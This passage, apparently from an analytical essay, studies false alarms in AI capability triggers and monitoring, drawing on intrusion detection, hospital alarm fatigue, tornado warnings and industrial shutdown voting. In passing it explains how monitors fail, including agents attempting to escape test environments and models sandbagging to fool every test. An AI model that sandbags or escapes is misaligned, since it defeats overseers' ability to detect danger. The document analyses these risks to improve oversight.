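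The test is equally accurate in both cases. The number of false alarms barely changes, but there are ten times as many real ones. The absence of an alarm also becomes less reassuring, because the share of cleared models that are dangerous rises from 0.2% to 2.6%.

Odds are often easier to work with. An alarm from this test multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by d/a, which is 18. At a base rate of 2%, the odds are 1 to 49 before the test and 18 to 49 after an alarm.

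Repeated testing makes an alarm much weaker evidence of danger. In the earlier example of 120 independent checks, about 70% of harmless models set off at least one alarm. Even if the checks caught every dangerous model, at least one alarm would multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by only 1.4. At a base rate of 2%, fewer than 3% of the models that set off an alarm would be dangerous.

### Axelsson's analysis of intrusion detection

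Axelsson's classic statement of the problem, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records.

If the detector catches every break-in and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does. He also expected a security officer to start ignoring a detector whose alarms were mostly false.

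Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the problem remained. The data-mining detectors that were fashionable when Axelsson wrote had never become practical because their false-positive rates stayed too high.

An AI developer that monitors its agents faces almost the same problem as Axelsson's security officer. Suppose its agents take a million actions a day, two of them dangerous, and the monitor catches both while wrongly flagging 1 in 100,000 of the rest. It raises ten false alarms and two real ones. If the agents take ten times as many actions and two are still dangerous, the monitor raises a hundred false alarms for the same two real ones. Axelsson expected this trend in computer networks, because faster machines would produce more logs without a matching rise in break-ins.

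A developer tests a few major models a year, compared with 100,000 events a day. The share of major models with dangerous abilities can also rise quickly.

### The base rate for frontier models

In 2024, Karnofsky wrote in the primer for the Carnegie Endowment that even the best models probably could not yet significantly increase the number of people able to deploy catastrophic weapons. If so, the base rate of models with that ability was close to zero, and nearly every alarm would have been false.

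OpenAI's ratings have risen since then. In July 2025, the company decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which it requires safeguards before release, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. It first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical in September. The two models it launched on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are Critical in hacking and High in biology and chemistry, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

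These ratings can't simply stand in for the base rate. A company may give a high rating as a precaution, so the ratings may include false alarms. If s is the share of models that trip a trigger, and the developer knows the test's error rates, it can estimate the base rate as

b = (s − a)/(d − a)

With the test above, if 10% of models set off the trigger, the estimated base rate would be about 6%. But this estimate requires many models and well-measured error rates, and no developer has both for its most advanced models.

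For a single new model, the developer can use what it already knows to estimate the probability that the model exceeds the limit before any alarm. If the last model came close to the limit and the new one is much larger, 50% might be a reasonable estimate, and an alarm would then be 95% likely to be real. A small, cheap model from the same company might deserve a much lower estimate.

As capabilities grow, the base rate of models exceeding any fixed limit should rise from near zero towards 100%. The argument that triggers are unjustified because dangerous models are rare therefore gets weaker each year. It becomes stronger again when a developer adds a higher limit that no model has reached. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement but has not reached the Critical level, so early alarms for that level may be mostly false.

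### The decision rule

A company doesn't need to believe that an alarm is probably real before it pauses. Let q be the chance that the alarm is real, C the cost of a needless pause, and L the loss that a warranted pause prevents, after subtracting the cost of the pause itself. On average, pausing gains qL and loses (1 − q)C. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger, which means

q/(1 − q) > C/L

The left side is the odds that the alarm is real. For the 27% alarm, the odds are 18 to 49, or about 0.37. If a needless pause loses a hundredth of what a warranted pause saves, C/L is 0.01, and the alarm's odds are about 37 times the odds needed to justify a pause. Over the 67 alarms, the 49 needless pauses lose 49C and the 18 warranted ones save 1,800C.

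Pausing is no longer worthwhile when C/L is above 0.37, meaning that a needless pause costs more than 37% of what a warranted one saves. At a base rate of 20%, however, pausing is worthwhile even if a needless pause costs four times what a warranted one saves.

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) applied the same reasoning to intrusion detection, Axelsson's field. It used a simulated Air Force network with 43 attempted break-ins among 660,000 sessions, and assumed that ignoring a break-in cost 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. At its best available setting, one detector caught 72% of the break-ins and produced about 99 false alarms a day. Only 24% of its alarms were real, but responding to all of them was still the lowest-cost policy.

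They also found limits beyond which the detector was useless. If more than about 0.7% of sessions were break-ins, treating every session as a break-in was cheaper. The AI example has a similar limit. With C/L at 0.01 and a base rate above about 9%, the risk is too high even when the test raises no alarm, and the company should hold back every model until it has a better test or adequate safeguards. A higher base rate makes alarms more likely to be correct, but it can also make the trigger redundant.

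Medicine has a similar rule that adds a third option, further testing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease from the risks of the test and the treatment. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and test further if it is in between, because the result could then change the decision.

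### What the rule means in money

In the earlier example, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks cost about $67 million. If that were the whole cost of a pause, an alarm with a 27% chance of being right would justify one only if pausing in response to a correct alarm prevented at least $250 million in expected damage, before subtracting the cost of the pause.

The expected damage from a disaster is much smaller than the damage if it happens. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a dangerous model carries a 5% yearly chance of disaster without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A pause that gets the safeguards in place a year earlier reduces the expected damage by 4.5% of the disaster's cost. The pause is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than about $5.6 billion, or about $18 billion if the pause also cost the developer $150 million in profit.

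These sums are below the $100 billion disasters that Karnofsky considered when looking for tripwires, but a $10 billion disaster would justify only the cheaper pause. A longer pause, or one that let a less careful rival take the lead, would need a larger benefit. A narrow pause needs a smaller one, so even a modest chance that the alarm was real could have been enough to justify the partial halt that OpenAI imposed on Astra in August.

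### Setting the trigger level

The rule can also set the trigger level. A score just above the trigger is weaker evidence than a score far above it, so the best level is the score at which pausing and continuing have the same expected cost. Take the 200-item test again, and suppose every harmless model has a true score of 55% and every dangerous one 65%. The best trigger levels are then:

| Base rate | C/L = 0.1 | C/L = 0.01 |
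|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66% | 63% |
| 2% | 62% | 59% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% |

The trigger should be set lower as dangerous models become more common. With C/L at 0.01, a rise in the base rate from 2% to 20% lowers the best trigger level by about 3 points and raises the false-positive rate from about 12% to about 36%. A developer that looked only at the false-positive rate would wrongly conclude that the trigger had got worse.

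Real models have more than two possible strengths, so nobody should use these levels directly. But any developer that sets a trigger level is implicitly assuming a base rate and a judgment of how bad a missed danger is compared with an unnecessary pause, and it could publish both.

### Guesses about harm

One objection is that L is a guess, and a large enough guess can justify any pause. If someone claims that a warranted pause prevents a million times as much harm as a needless one causes, even an alarm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is enough to justify pausing.

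This is a serious problem, but the company can apply the rule without a precise value of L. At a base rate of 2%, it only has to decide whether L is more than 2.7 times C. People who disagree about whether L is 50 or 500 times C can still agree to pause on an alarm.

The test is also useful only if L is not too large relative to C. After a test that raises no alarm at the same base rate, the odds that the model is dangerous are 2 to 931, so if L is more than about 466 times C, the company should pause anyway. Someone who defends a trigger by claiming that L is a million times C is therefore arguing for pausing every model, whatever its score, which would make the trigger pointless.

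At a base rate of 20%, the test affects the decision only if L is between about 0.2 and 38 times C. If a company fixed its estimate of L before testing, perhaps using the risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues recommend, it could not choose a figure to suit the result. The estimate could still be badly wrong, and one that is too low can justify ignoring every alarm.

### Pauses that only delay the harm

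If a company pauses for two weeks and then releases the same model with the same protections, it may only have postponed the disaster. At best, the pause reduces the public's exposure to the model by two weeks. With a 5% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, that reduction is worth about $190 million, less than the $250 million needed to justify the pause in the earlier example. If the company also retires the model two weeks later than it otherwise would have, the pause prevents almost nothing.

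The objection is therefore correct about pauses in which nothing changes, but it is much weaker when the developer uses the time to add protections, as Karnofsky intended in the primer. In the same example, installing the safeguards a year earlier would prevent $4.5 billion in expected damage.

OpenAI used the Astra delay this way. In tests designed to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. Some of the improvement might have happened without a delay, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

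A rival may also release an equally capable model with weaker protections, in which case the pause prevents only part of the harm. If C/L is 0.01 before allowing for this, a pause on a 27% alarm is still worthwhile if it loses 97% of its expected benefit. When C/L is closer to 0.3, losing a fifth of the benefit is enough to make the pause not worthwhile.

### The cost of lost credibility

The rule so far treats each alarm separately. If a false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next one, it has an extra cost, K, and the condition becomes

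qL > (1 − q)(C + K)

Pausing stops being worthwhile when K reaches L × q/(1 − q) − C. The table gives this value as a multiple of C.

| C/L | K needed when 27% of alarms are real | K needed when 82% are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 to 10 | 2.7 | 44 |
| 1 to 100 | 36 | 449 |

At a ratio of 1 to 100, the lost credibility from a single false alarm would have to do 36 times as much harm as the pause. This could happen, because credibility protects against the same large losses as the pause does. Suppose one real alarm is still to come, and a response to it is worth L. A false alarm today would have to lower the chance of that response by about 36 percentage points. With ten such alarms still to come, a drop of 3.6 points for each would be enough.

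At a base rate of 20%, with ten real alarms ahead, the loss would have to be about 45 points on each real alarm. The credibility objection is therefore strongest when dangerous models are rare but the developer still expects many real alarms. These conditions seldom occur together, because at a base rate of 2% the developer would have to test more than 500 models to get ten real alarms.

Real alarms can damage credibility too if nobody can prove they were real. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, describes a boy who warns of a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf and call him an alarmist, though a false alarm harms them much less than a missed wolf would. If K applied to every alarm, real or false, the break-even value at 1 to 100 would fall from 36C to about 26C.

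Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out how weather forecasters should adjust when false alarms make people less likely to respond. They estimated that answering an alarm would take $60 of the villagers' time and protect $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should call them whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms might then be false. In their model, people respond less often when forecasters issue warnings at lower probabilities.

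When responding cost 1% of the possible loss, the usual rule was to warn once the chance of the event reached 1%. Accounting for trust lost through false alarms could raise the best warning threshold to about 30% and cut expected costs by more than half when confident forecasts were common and people were only mildly intolerant of false alarms. When events were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because those people responded only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters could hardly ever give.

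Raising the trigger threshold to protect credibility may therefore achieve little in the early years of a new AI danger, when developers can rarely be confident that an alarm is real. Roulston and Smith assumed the link between false alarms and how people respond to warnings rather than measuring it, and they called it poorly understood.

False alarms can make an indicator less credible, but an automatic trigger limits the damage because the pause happens whether or not anyone believes the alarm. Lost credibility still matters for people who can choose how to respond, such as staff who investigate alerts, executives who can rewrite the policy, and governments deciding whether to act on a company's warning.

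## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and public warnings

The fourth premise is that false alarms weaken people's response to later alarms. AI developers have had too few alarms to test this, but hospitals have had millions, and US forecasters have issued tornado warnings for decades.

*Alarm fatigue* is a slower or weaker response to alarms among people who have heard many that needed no action. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it only loosely. Their working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness. Studies most often measured alarm fatigue with questionnaires, so much of the literature covers how worn out nurses feel rather than how long they take to respond.

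### Why people stop responding

Some people match how often they respond to alarms to how often the alarms are real. If one alarm in four is real, they respond to about one in four. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students do a demanding hand-eye task while cockpit alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, and the rest followed an all-or-none strategy. The students were busy throughout, so the differences between conditions are mainly due to reliability, though no lives depended on their responses.

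Matching is a poor strategy when real and false alarms look alike. In the earlier example with a base rate of 2%, a test flagged 18 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones. Staff who picked 27% of those alarms at random would act on 18, only about five of which would be for dangerous models. If a needless pause does a hundredth of the harm that a warranted one prevents, they should act on all 67. At a base rate of 20%, matching does much less damage, because staff would still act on about 147 of the 180 real alarms.

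A nurse can check only so many alarms in an hour, real or false, and Michels and colleagues note that too many true alarms can also cause fatigue. Operators of industrial plants have the same problem when hundreds of alarms arrive together. More accurate alarms do not help much if there are still too many of them.

A third possibility is that, after enough false alarms, staff may come to distrust the monitor and ignore it even in a real emergency. This distrust could outlast the fault that caused it, because staff who ignore alarms are slow to notice that they have improved. It could also spread from one unreliable alarm to others on the same machine.

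### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 audible alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Those 12,671 were only about 0.5% of all the alarms, and one patient, whose heartbeat registered faintly in six of the monitor's seven channels, produced 45% of them. About 32% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which is quickly fatal, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

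Many correct alarms were useless too. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Another patient had a heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute on a monitor set to sound at 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. An AI model whose true score is right at the trigger level would also set off repeated alarms if the developer kept testing it.

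For this reason, hospital researchers often count *non-actionable* alarms, which include both false alarms and correct ones that need no response. Similarly, if an AI trigger has a wide safety margin, even a correct trip inside that margin could tire the people who handle it.

### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 13% in intensive care and 1% on the general ward needed action. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no staff in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They then estimated how the typical response time varied with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off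 in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, responses slowed mostly because a minority of alarms went unanswered for a very long time. Nurses' median response time was 8.3 minutes in the noisiest group, slightly shorter than the 9.8 minutes in the quietest group. But a quarter of the alarms in the noisiest group went unanswered for about 58 minutes or more, compared with 18 minutes or more in the quietest.

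This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients. A nurse may also have learned, correctly, that one child's monitor kept going off when no action was needed. That would be matching, which isn't obviously a mistake on a ward where 99% of alarms need no action.

The same team's larger study weakens the case for a short-term effect. Livernois reports in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* that it covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how fast nurses responded, but workload did. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, those with more than one took 10.6, and response times lengthened by 15% with each hour of the shift.

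Bonafide and colleagues suggested that years of exposure to alarms may matter more than exposure in the last two hours. Nurses with no more than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, while the others took 8.8. This fits their suggestion, but experienced nurses may also be better at judging which alarms can wait. In a survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in reported fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This gives the long-term explanation little support, although such a small survey could have missed a moderate difference.

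Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when alarms are frequent. In Bonafide and colleagues' larger study, nurses reached patients with potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months, or 10 to 18 per nurse per hour. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms within 11 seconds and milder ones within 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm severe alarms and about 21 seconds longer to confirm milder ones.

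Confirming an alarm can mean only pressing a button, so these times may understate how long staff took to respond. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell which alarms were false. Shared responsibility may also help explain why alarms go unanswered. Almost everyone they interviewed said the whole team was responsible for alarms, and one doctor described colleagues who assumed that a beeping monitor was someone else's problem.

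### Deaths and ignored drug warnings

*Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) is the usual source for the claim that alarm fatigue kills patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, had reports of 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries. ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, dates these reports to between January 2009 and June 2012 and notes that hospitals underreport such events. A database kept by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US, listed more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years.

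These counts show that alarm failures can be fatal, but not how many of the deaths were due to fatigue. A death can be alarm-related because someone set the alarm's limits wrongly or because nobody was close enough to hear it. Drew and colleagues describe a patient at a prestigious hospital who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

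Doctors ignore warnings on screens as well. When a doctor orders a drug that might interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, the hospital's software shows an alert, which the doctor can override. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found override rates of 49% to 96% in the studies it reviewed. Many overrides are sensible. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that doctors overrode about 53% of alerts, and that roughly half of a sample of those overrides were appropriate. The other half are more worrying, and an override rate alone doesn't show how many overrides were appropriate.

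### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Hospitals can remove a large share of alarms by changing a few settings. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reports that Boston Medical Center cut audible cardiac alarms on one unit by 89% after changing the heart rate settings. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's head of clinical engineering said that staff then responded more because every alarm that still sounded needed action. Matching would predict this change, but the evidence for it is the impression of someone involved in the project, not a measurement.

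Calculations suggest that a short delay before an alarm sounds would also help. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit*, found that staff ignored 41% of alarms. Pierson (2009) explains in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* that, by their calculation, waiting 19 seconds to see whether a problem persisted would eliminate 67% of the ignored and ineffective alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of the 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less, which suggests that a delay would work elsewhere too.

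The delay would also hold back every real alarm by 19 seconds. On the children's ward in Bonafide and colleagues' first study, where nurses took about eight minutes to respond even in the quietest group, that would add roughly 4% to the wait. The percentage would be much larger in a cardiac unit where someone normally arrives within a minute.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine recent studies and found that researchers rarely measured whether patients did better or worse after such changes. None of the nine was a large randomised trial across several hospitals. In one, a children's unit widened the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15%, which cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%, reportedly without compromising safety. However, serious harm is so rare on most wards that a single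 unit could easily miss a small increase. In another study, the total number of alarms rose after nurses tailored the limits to each patient.

The result that fits the theory worst comes from Harlem Hospital in New York, where the intensive-care unit raised its alarm thresholds and told staff to respond very quickly to the remaining alarms. Zoler reports in *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times* that alarms fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but the share that staff answered within 60 seconds also fell, from 60% one month into the programme to 12% after four months.

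If overload had been the only problem, the nurses should have got faster. Perhaps they still distrusted the monitors, or perhaps the training briefly improved responses and the effect wore off, in which case 60% was an unusually good month. The result comes from one unit and was reported in a conference presentation, so it doesn't refute the idea that fewer alarms help. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't count on a better-tuned alarm alone to restore people's attention.

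### Tornado warnings

Most US tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2008, 75% of warnings were issued for an area and period in which no tornado touched down. Forecasters call this share the *false-alarm ratio*, which is one minus the predictive value.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes since 1986 across parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

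Surveys that asked people directly have mostly found less of a false-alarm effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates had no relation to the actual false alarm ratio in their county. That ratio also didn't predict whether they took protective action. Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), likewise found that residents didn't know their county's ratio, but they also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves.

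Both sides could be right, because a change in behaviour too small for a survey to detect can have a large effect on deaths. Suppose nearly all tornado deaths are among people who did not take shelter, and false alarms reduce the share who shelter from 90% to 88%. The unsheltered share then grows from 10% to 12% of the population, so deaths rise by about a fifth, which is in the middle of Simmons and Sutter's range. A survey would need about 3,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that two-point difference, which is nearly twice as many people in total as Lim and colleagues had.

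Each result has another possible explanation. People who tell an interviewer that they would shelter may instead go out on the porch to look. Regions with many false alarms may also have more mobile homes, more tornadoes at night, or storms that are harder to see coming, and a regression can correct only for measured differences. I would put some weight on both results.

If the effect is real, it is probably small for each false alarm. In the illustration, many false warnings over several years together reduce sheltering by two percentage points. The earlier calculation of lost credibility assumed that dangerous models were rare and that one real alarm was still to come. Under those assumptions, pausing was a mistake only if a single false alarm lowered the chance of a response by at least about 36 percentage points.

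### Boards and monitoring staff

A developer's board gets far fewer alarms than a nurse does. At the earlier average of 1.2 false alarms per harmless model, the board of a company that trained five such models a year would get about six false alarms a year. A nurse in the busiest of the Swedish emergency departments gets six alarms in 20 minutes.

With six alarms a year, directors will have enough attention for each one and days to study it. They could still start responding only about as often as past alarms proved right, or come to distrust the tests. Neither requires hundreds of alarms, and one mistaken pause that wasted $67 million might damage a board's trust more than a thousand monitor alarms damage a nurse's. Tornado warnings are a closer comparison than hospital monitors, because residents also get only occasional warnings and must interrupt what they are doing. But a false tornado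 warning takes less than an hour of a family's time, and the family, unlike a board, cannot change the rules for issuing the next one.

The hospital evidence applies much better to the staff who check alerts from monitoring systems. At its busiest, the monitor in the earlier example raised 100 false alarms and two real ones a day. Checking all 102 could take 51 hours if each took 30 minutes, the limit OpenAI set for its most serious alerts. Three people working one eight-hour shift each would have about 14 minutes per alert. OpenAI pages staff only for those serious alerts, so their workload may be much lower.

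Staff who treated alerts as serious only as often as past alerts had proved real would take about two of the 102 seriously. If they couldn't tell the alerts apart, they would very probably miss both real ones. Staff can usually tell them apart to some extent by reading the logs. In laboratory experiments, giving people a way to check whether an alarm was valid greatly reduced the effect of false alarms, although the workload from other tasks still mattered. The time available for each alert may therefore matter more than the share that are false.

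Alarm fatigue would also look different at OpenAI than on a hospital ward. OpenAI's default is to pause, so staff can't ignore an alert, but someone who has already dismissed 50 alerts that day may accept the first innocent explanation that comes to mind.

A hard trigger does not protect against alarm fatigue if it depends on alerts that staff have confirmed. Suppose a company must pause after three confirmed attempts by its agents to escape a test environment. If three attempts occur but tired staff wrongly dismiss one, the count stops at two and the company does not pause, even though its board would have followed the rule.

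## Spurious shutdowns in process plants and nuclear reactors

Large industrial plants use both *alarms*, which alert operators that they need to act, and *automatic shutdowns*, or trips, which stop the equipment without human action. If the pressure in a tank rises too far, an alarm first prompts an operator to lower it. If the pressure keeps rising, a separate system closes valves or cuts the power.

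A pause under a hard trigger works like a trip in that operators cannot ignore it, but alarm fatigue can still affect the people who look after the trip. They decide how soon to repair a faulty sensor, whether to switch the trip off temporarily (a *bypass*), and how much to check before restarting. An AI developer's staff would make similar decisions about fixing a faulty test, exempting an urgent training run, and restarting after a pause.

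### The Milford Haven explosion

Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded on 24 July 1994. In about 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms. That is one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to read, understand and act on them.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists several other failings. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

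Operators at Milford Haven were mainly overwhelmed by the number of alarms rather than distrustful of them. Many of the alarms may have been correct, since serious trouble in a plant pushes many readings out of range at once. The case supports automatic shutdowns, which do not depend on anyone reading 275 messages. An AI developer could likewise get most of its alerts during a real emergency, when its staff have the least time to study them.

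Plants had acquired so many alarms partly because alarms had become easy to add. In older control rooms, each alarm needed its own wiring and a space on the panel, so engineers sometimes had to remove one to add another. After computers replaced the panels, an engineer could add an alarm by typing in a value. Some installers set alarms at 20% and 80% of every instrument's range out of habit. Adding another alert to an AI monitoring system is just as easy.

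### Limits on alarm rates

In 1999, a British association of equipment users published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. A US standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009, and an international one, IEC 62682, built on it in 2014. In all three, one measure of an alarm system is how many alarms each operator receives.

| Situation | Alarms per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1 every 10 minutes, or about 150 a day | Very likely acceptable |
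| Normal operation | 2 every 10 minutes, or about 300 a day | About the most an operator can manage |
| Plant upset | More than 10 in 10 minutes | An alarm flood |

Operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about 25 times the rate that counts as a flood. Nurses in the three Swedish emergency departments received 10 to 18 alarms an hour, mostly near or above the 12 an hour that the standards define as manageable for a plant operator.

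The limits apply to all alarms, true or false. ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as requiring a timely response, so engineers should remove any alarm that doesn't need one, even if it is accurate.

An AI developer could use the same method but would need different numbers. An operator can deal with many plant alarms in a minute or two each, so 150 a day is manageable, but one person could not check 150 AI alerts a day if each took half an hour.

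### False trips as a design target

Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems usually estimate both the chance that a system will fail when needed and how often it will stop the plant needlessly. They don't expect either figure to be zero, but they set a limit for each and choose sensors, wiring and repair schedules to meet both limits.

Suppose a pressure sensor gives a false trip signal once every ten years and keeps giving it until someone repairs the sensor, which takes about four days, or 0.01 years. If one sensor can stop the plant, it will cause a needless shutdown every ten years on average. If the plant has three sensors and stops only when two agree, a second sensor has to fail before anyone has repaired the first. With λ as each sensor's yearly rate of false signals and r as the repair time in years, the rate of false trips is

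false trips per year = 6 × λ² × r

The rate of false trips is 6 × 0.1² × 0.01, or 0.0006 a year, which is about one every 1,700 years. The 6 is the number of ways to pick which sensor fails first and which fails second.

This result depends on prompt repairs. If staff leave the first faulty sensor signalling, a false signal from either of the other two will stop the plant. That would happen about once every five years, twice as often as with a single sensor. Staff who have stopped caring about the system can therefore make a very good design perform badly by putting off a repair.

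### Voting between sensors

A test of an AI model gives a single verdict instead of running continuously, so it is easier to work with the chance of an error each time. Suppose each *channel*, meaning a sensor or test with its own verdict, gives a false trip 5% of the time when there is no danger and misses 5% of real dangers. If the errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for shutting down | False trips | Misses |
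|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two channels | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Both of two channels | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| At least two of three channels | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Suppose each channel is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. If either of two channels can stop the plant, a safe plant is shut down 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, and a real hazard is missed 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. Requiring both channels to signal danger reduces spurious shutdowns to 0.25% but raises misses to 9.75%. With three channels, if any two can stop the plant, both rates are 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%.

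With two channels, the designer has to decide whether a missed shutdown or a needless one is worse. Letting either channel stop the plant makes sense if a miss could kill people and a restart is cheap, but if a needless shutdown is itself dangerous, it makes sense to require both. Two-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error about sevenfold but requires a third channel.

### Errors that channels share

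Voting works much less well when the same fault affects every channel. Three pressure sensors on one blocked pipe will all give the same wrong reading. Engineers call the share of a channel's errors that strike all the channels together the *beta factor*. In the 5% example, its effect is:

| Share of errors in common | False trips, two of three | Misses, either of two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.25% |
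| A fifth | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Half | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If a fifth of the errors are shared, two-of-three voting causes twice as many false trips as it would if all errors were independent, and the either-of-two rule misses nearly five times as many dangers. In the earlier pressure sensor example, if 5% of false signals affected all three sensors, those signals alone would stop the plant once every 200 years, about nine times as often as the independent failures.

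When a reactor uses the same instruments for normal control and automatic shutdown, a single fault can defeat its protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes an experimental reactor in Idaho where a failure of such shared instruments caused an accident on 18 November 1958. Stephen Hanauer, who joined the US government's advisory committee on reactor safety in 1965, argued for separate instruments, but the industry played down the concern.

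Backup equipment can have the same weakness. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, had six engines in separate rooms so that a fire in one room would leave the other engines running. But the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that the rooms' air intakes were close enough together for one cloud of gas to affect all six engines.

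Tests of AI models share many errors. A developer may run three hacking tests with the same software, time limit and AI grader. A time limit that is too short could then make all three miss a dangerous model, and a lenient grader could make all three give a false alarm. Leaked test material and sandbagging could also affect every test. Three such tests might be little better than one, however the developer combines their results.

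A developer could measure some of this overlap by running the tests on many models whose abilities it already knows and counting how often the tests are wrong about the same model. This would teach it little about sandbagging, though, unless some of those models had learned to hide their abilities.

### Automatic shutdowns at US reactors

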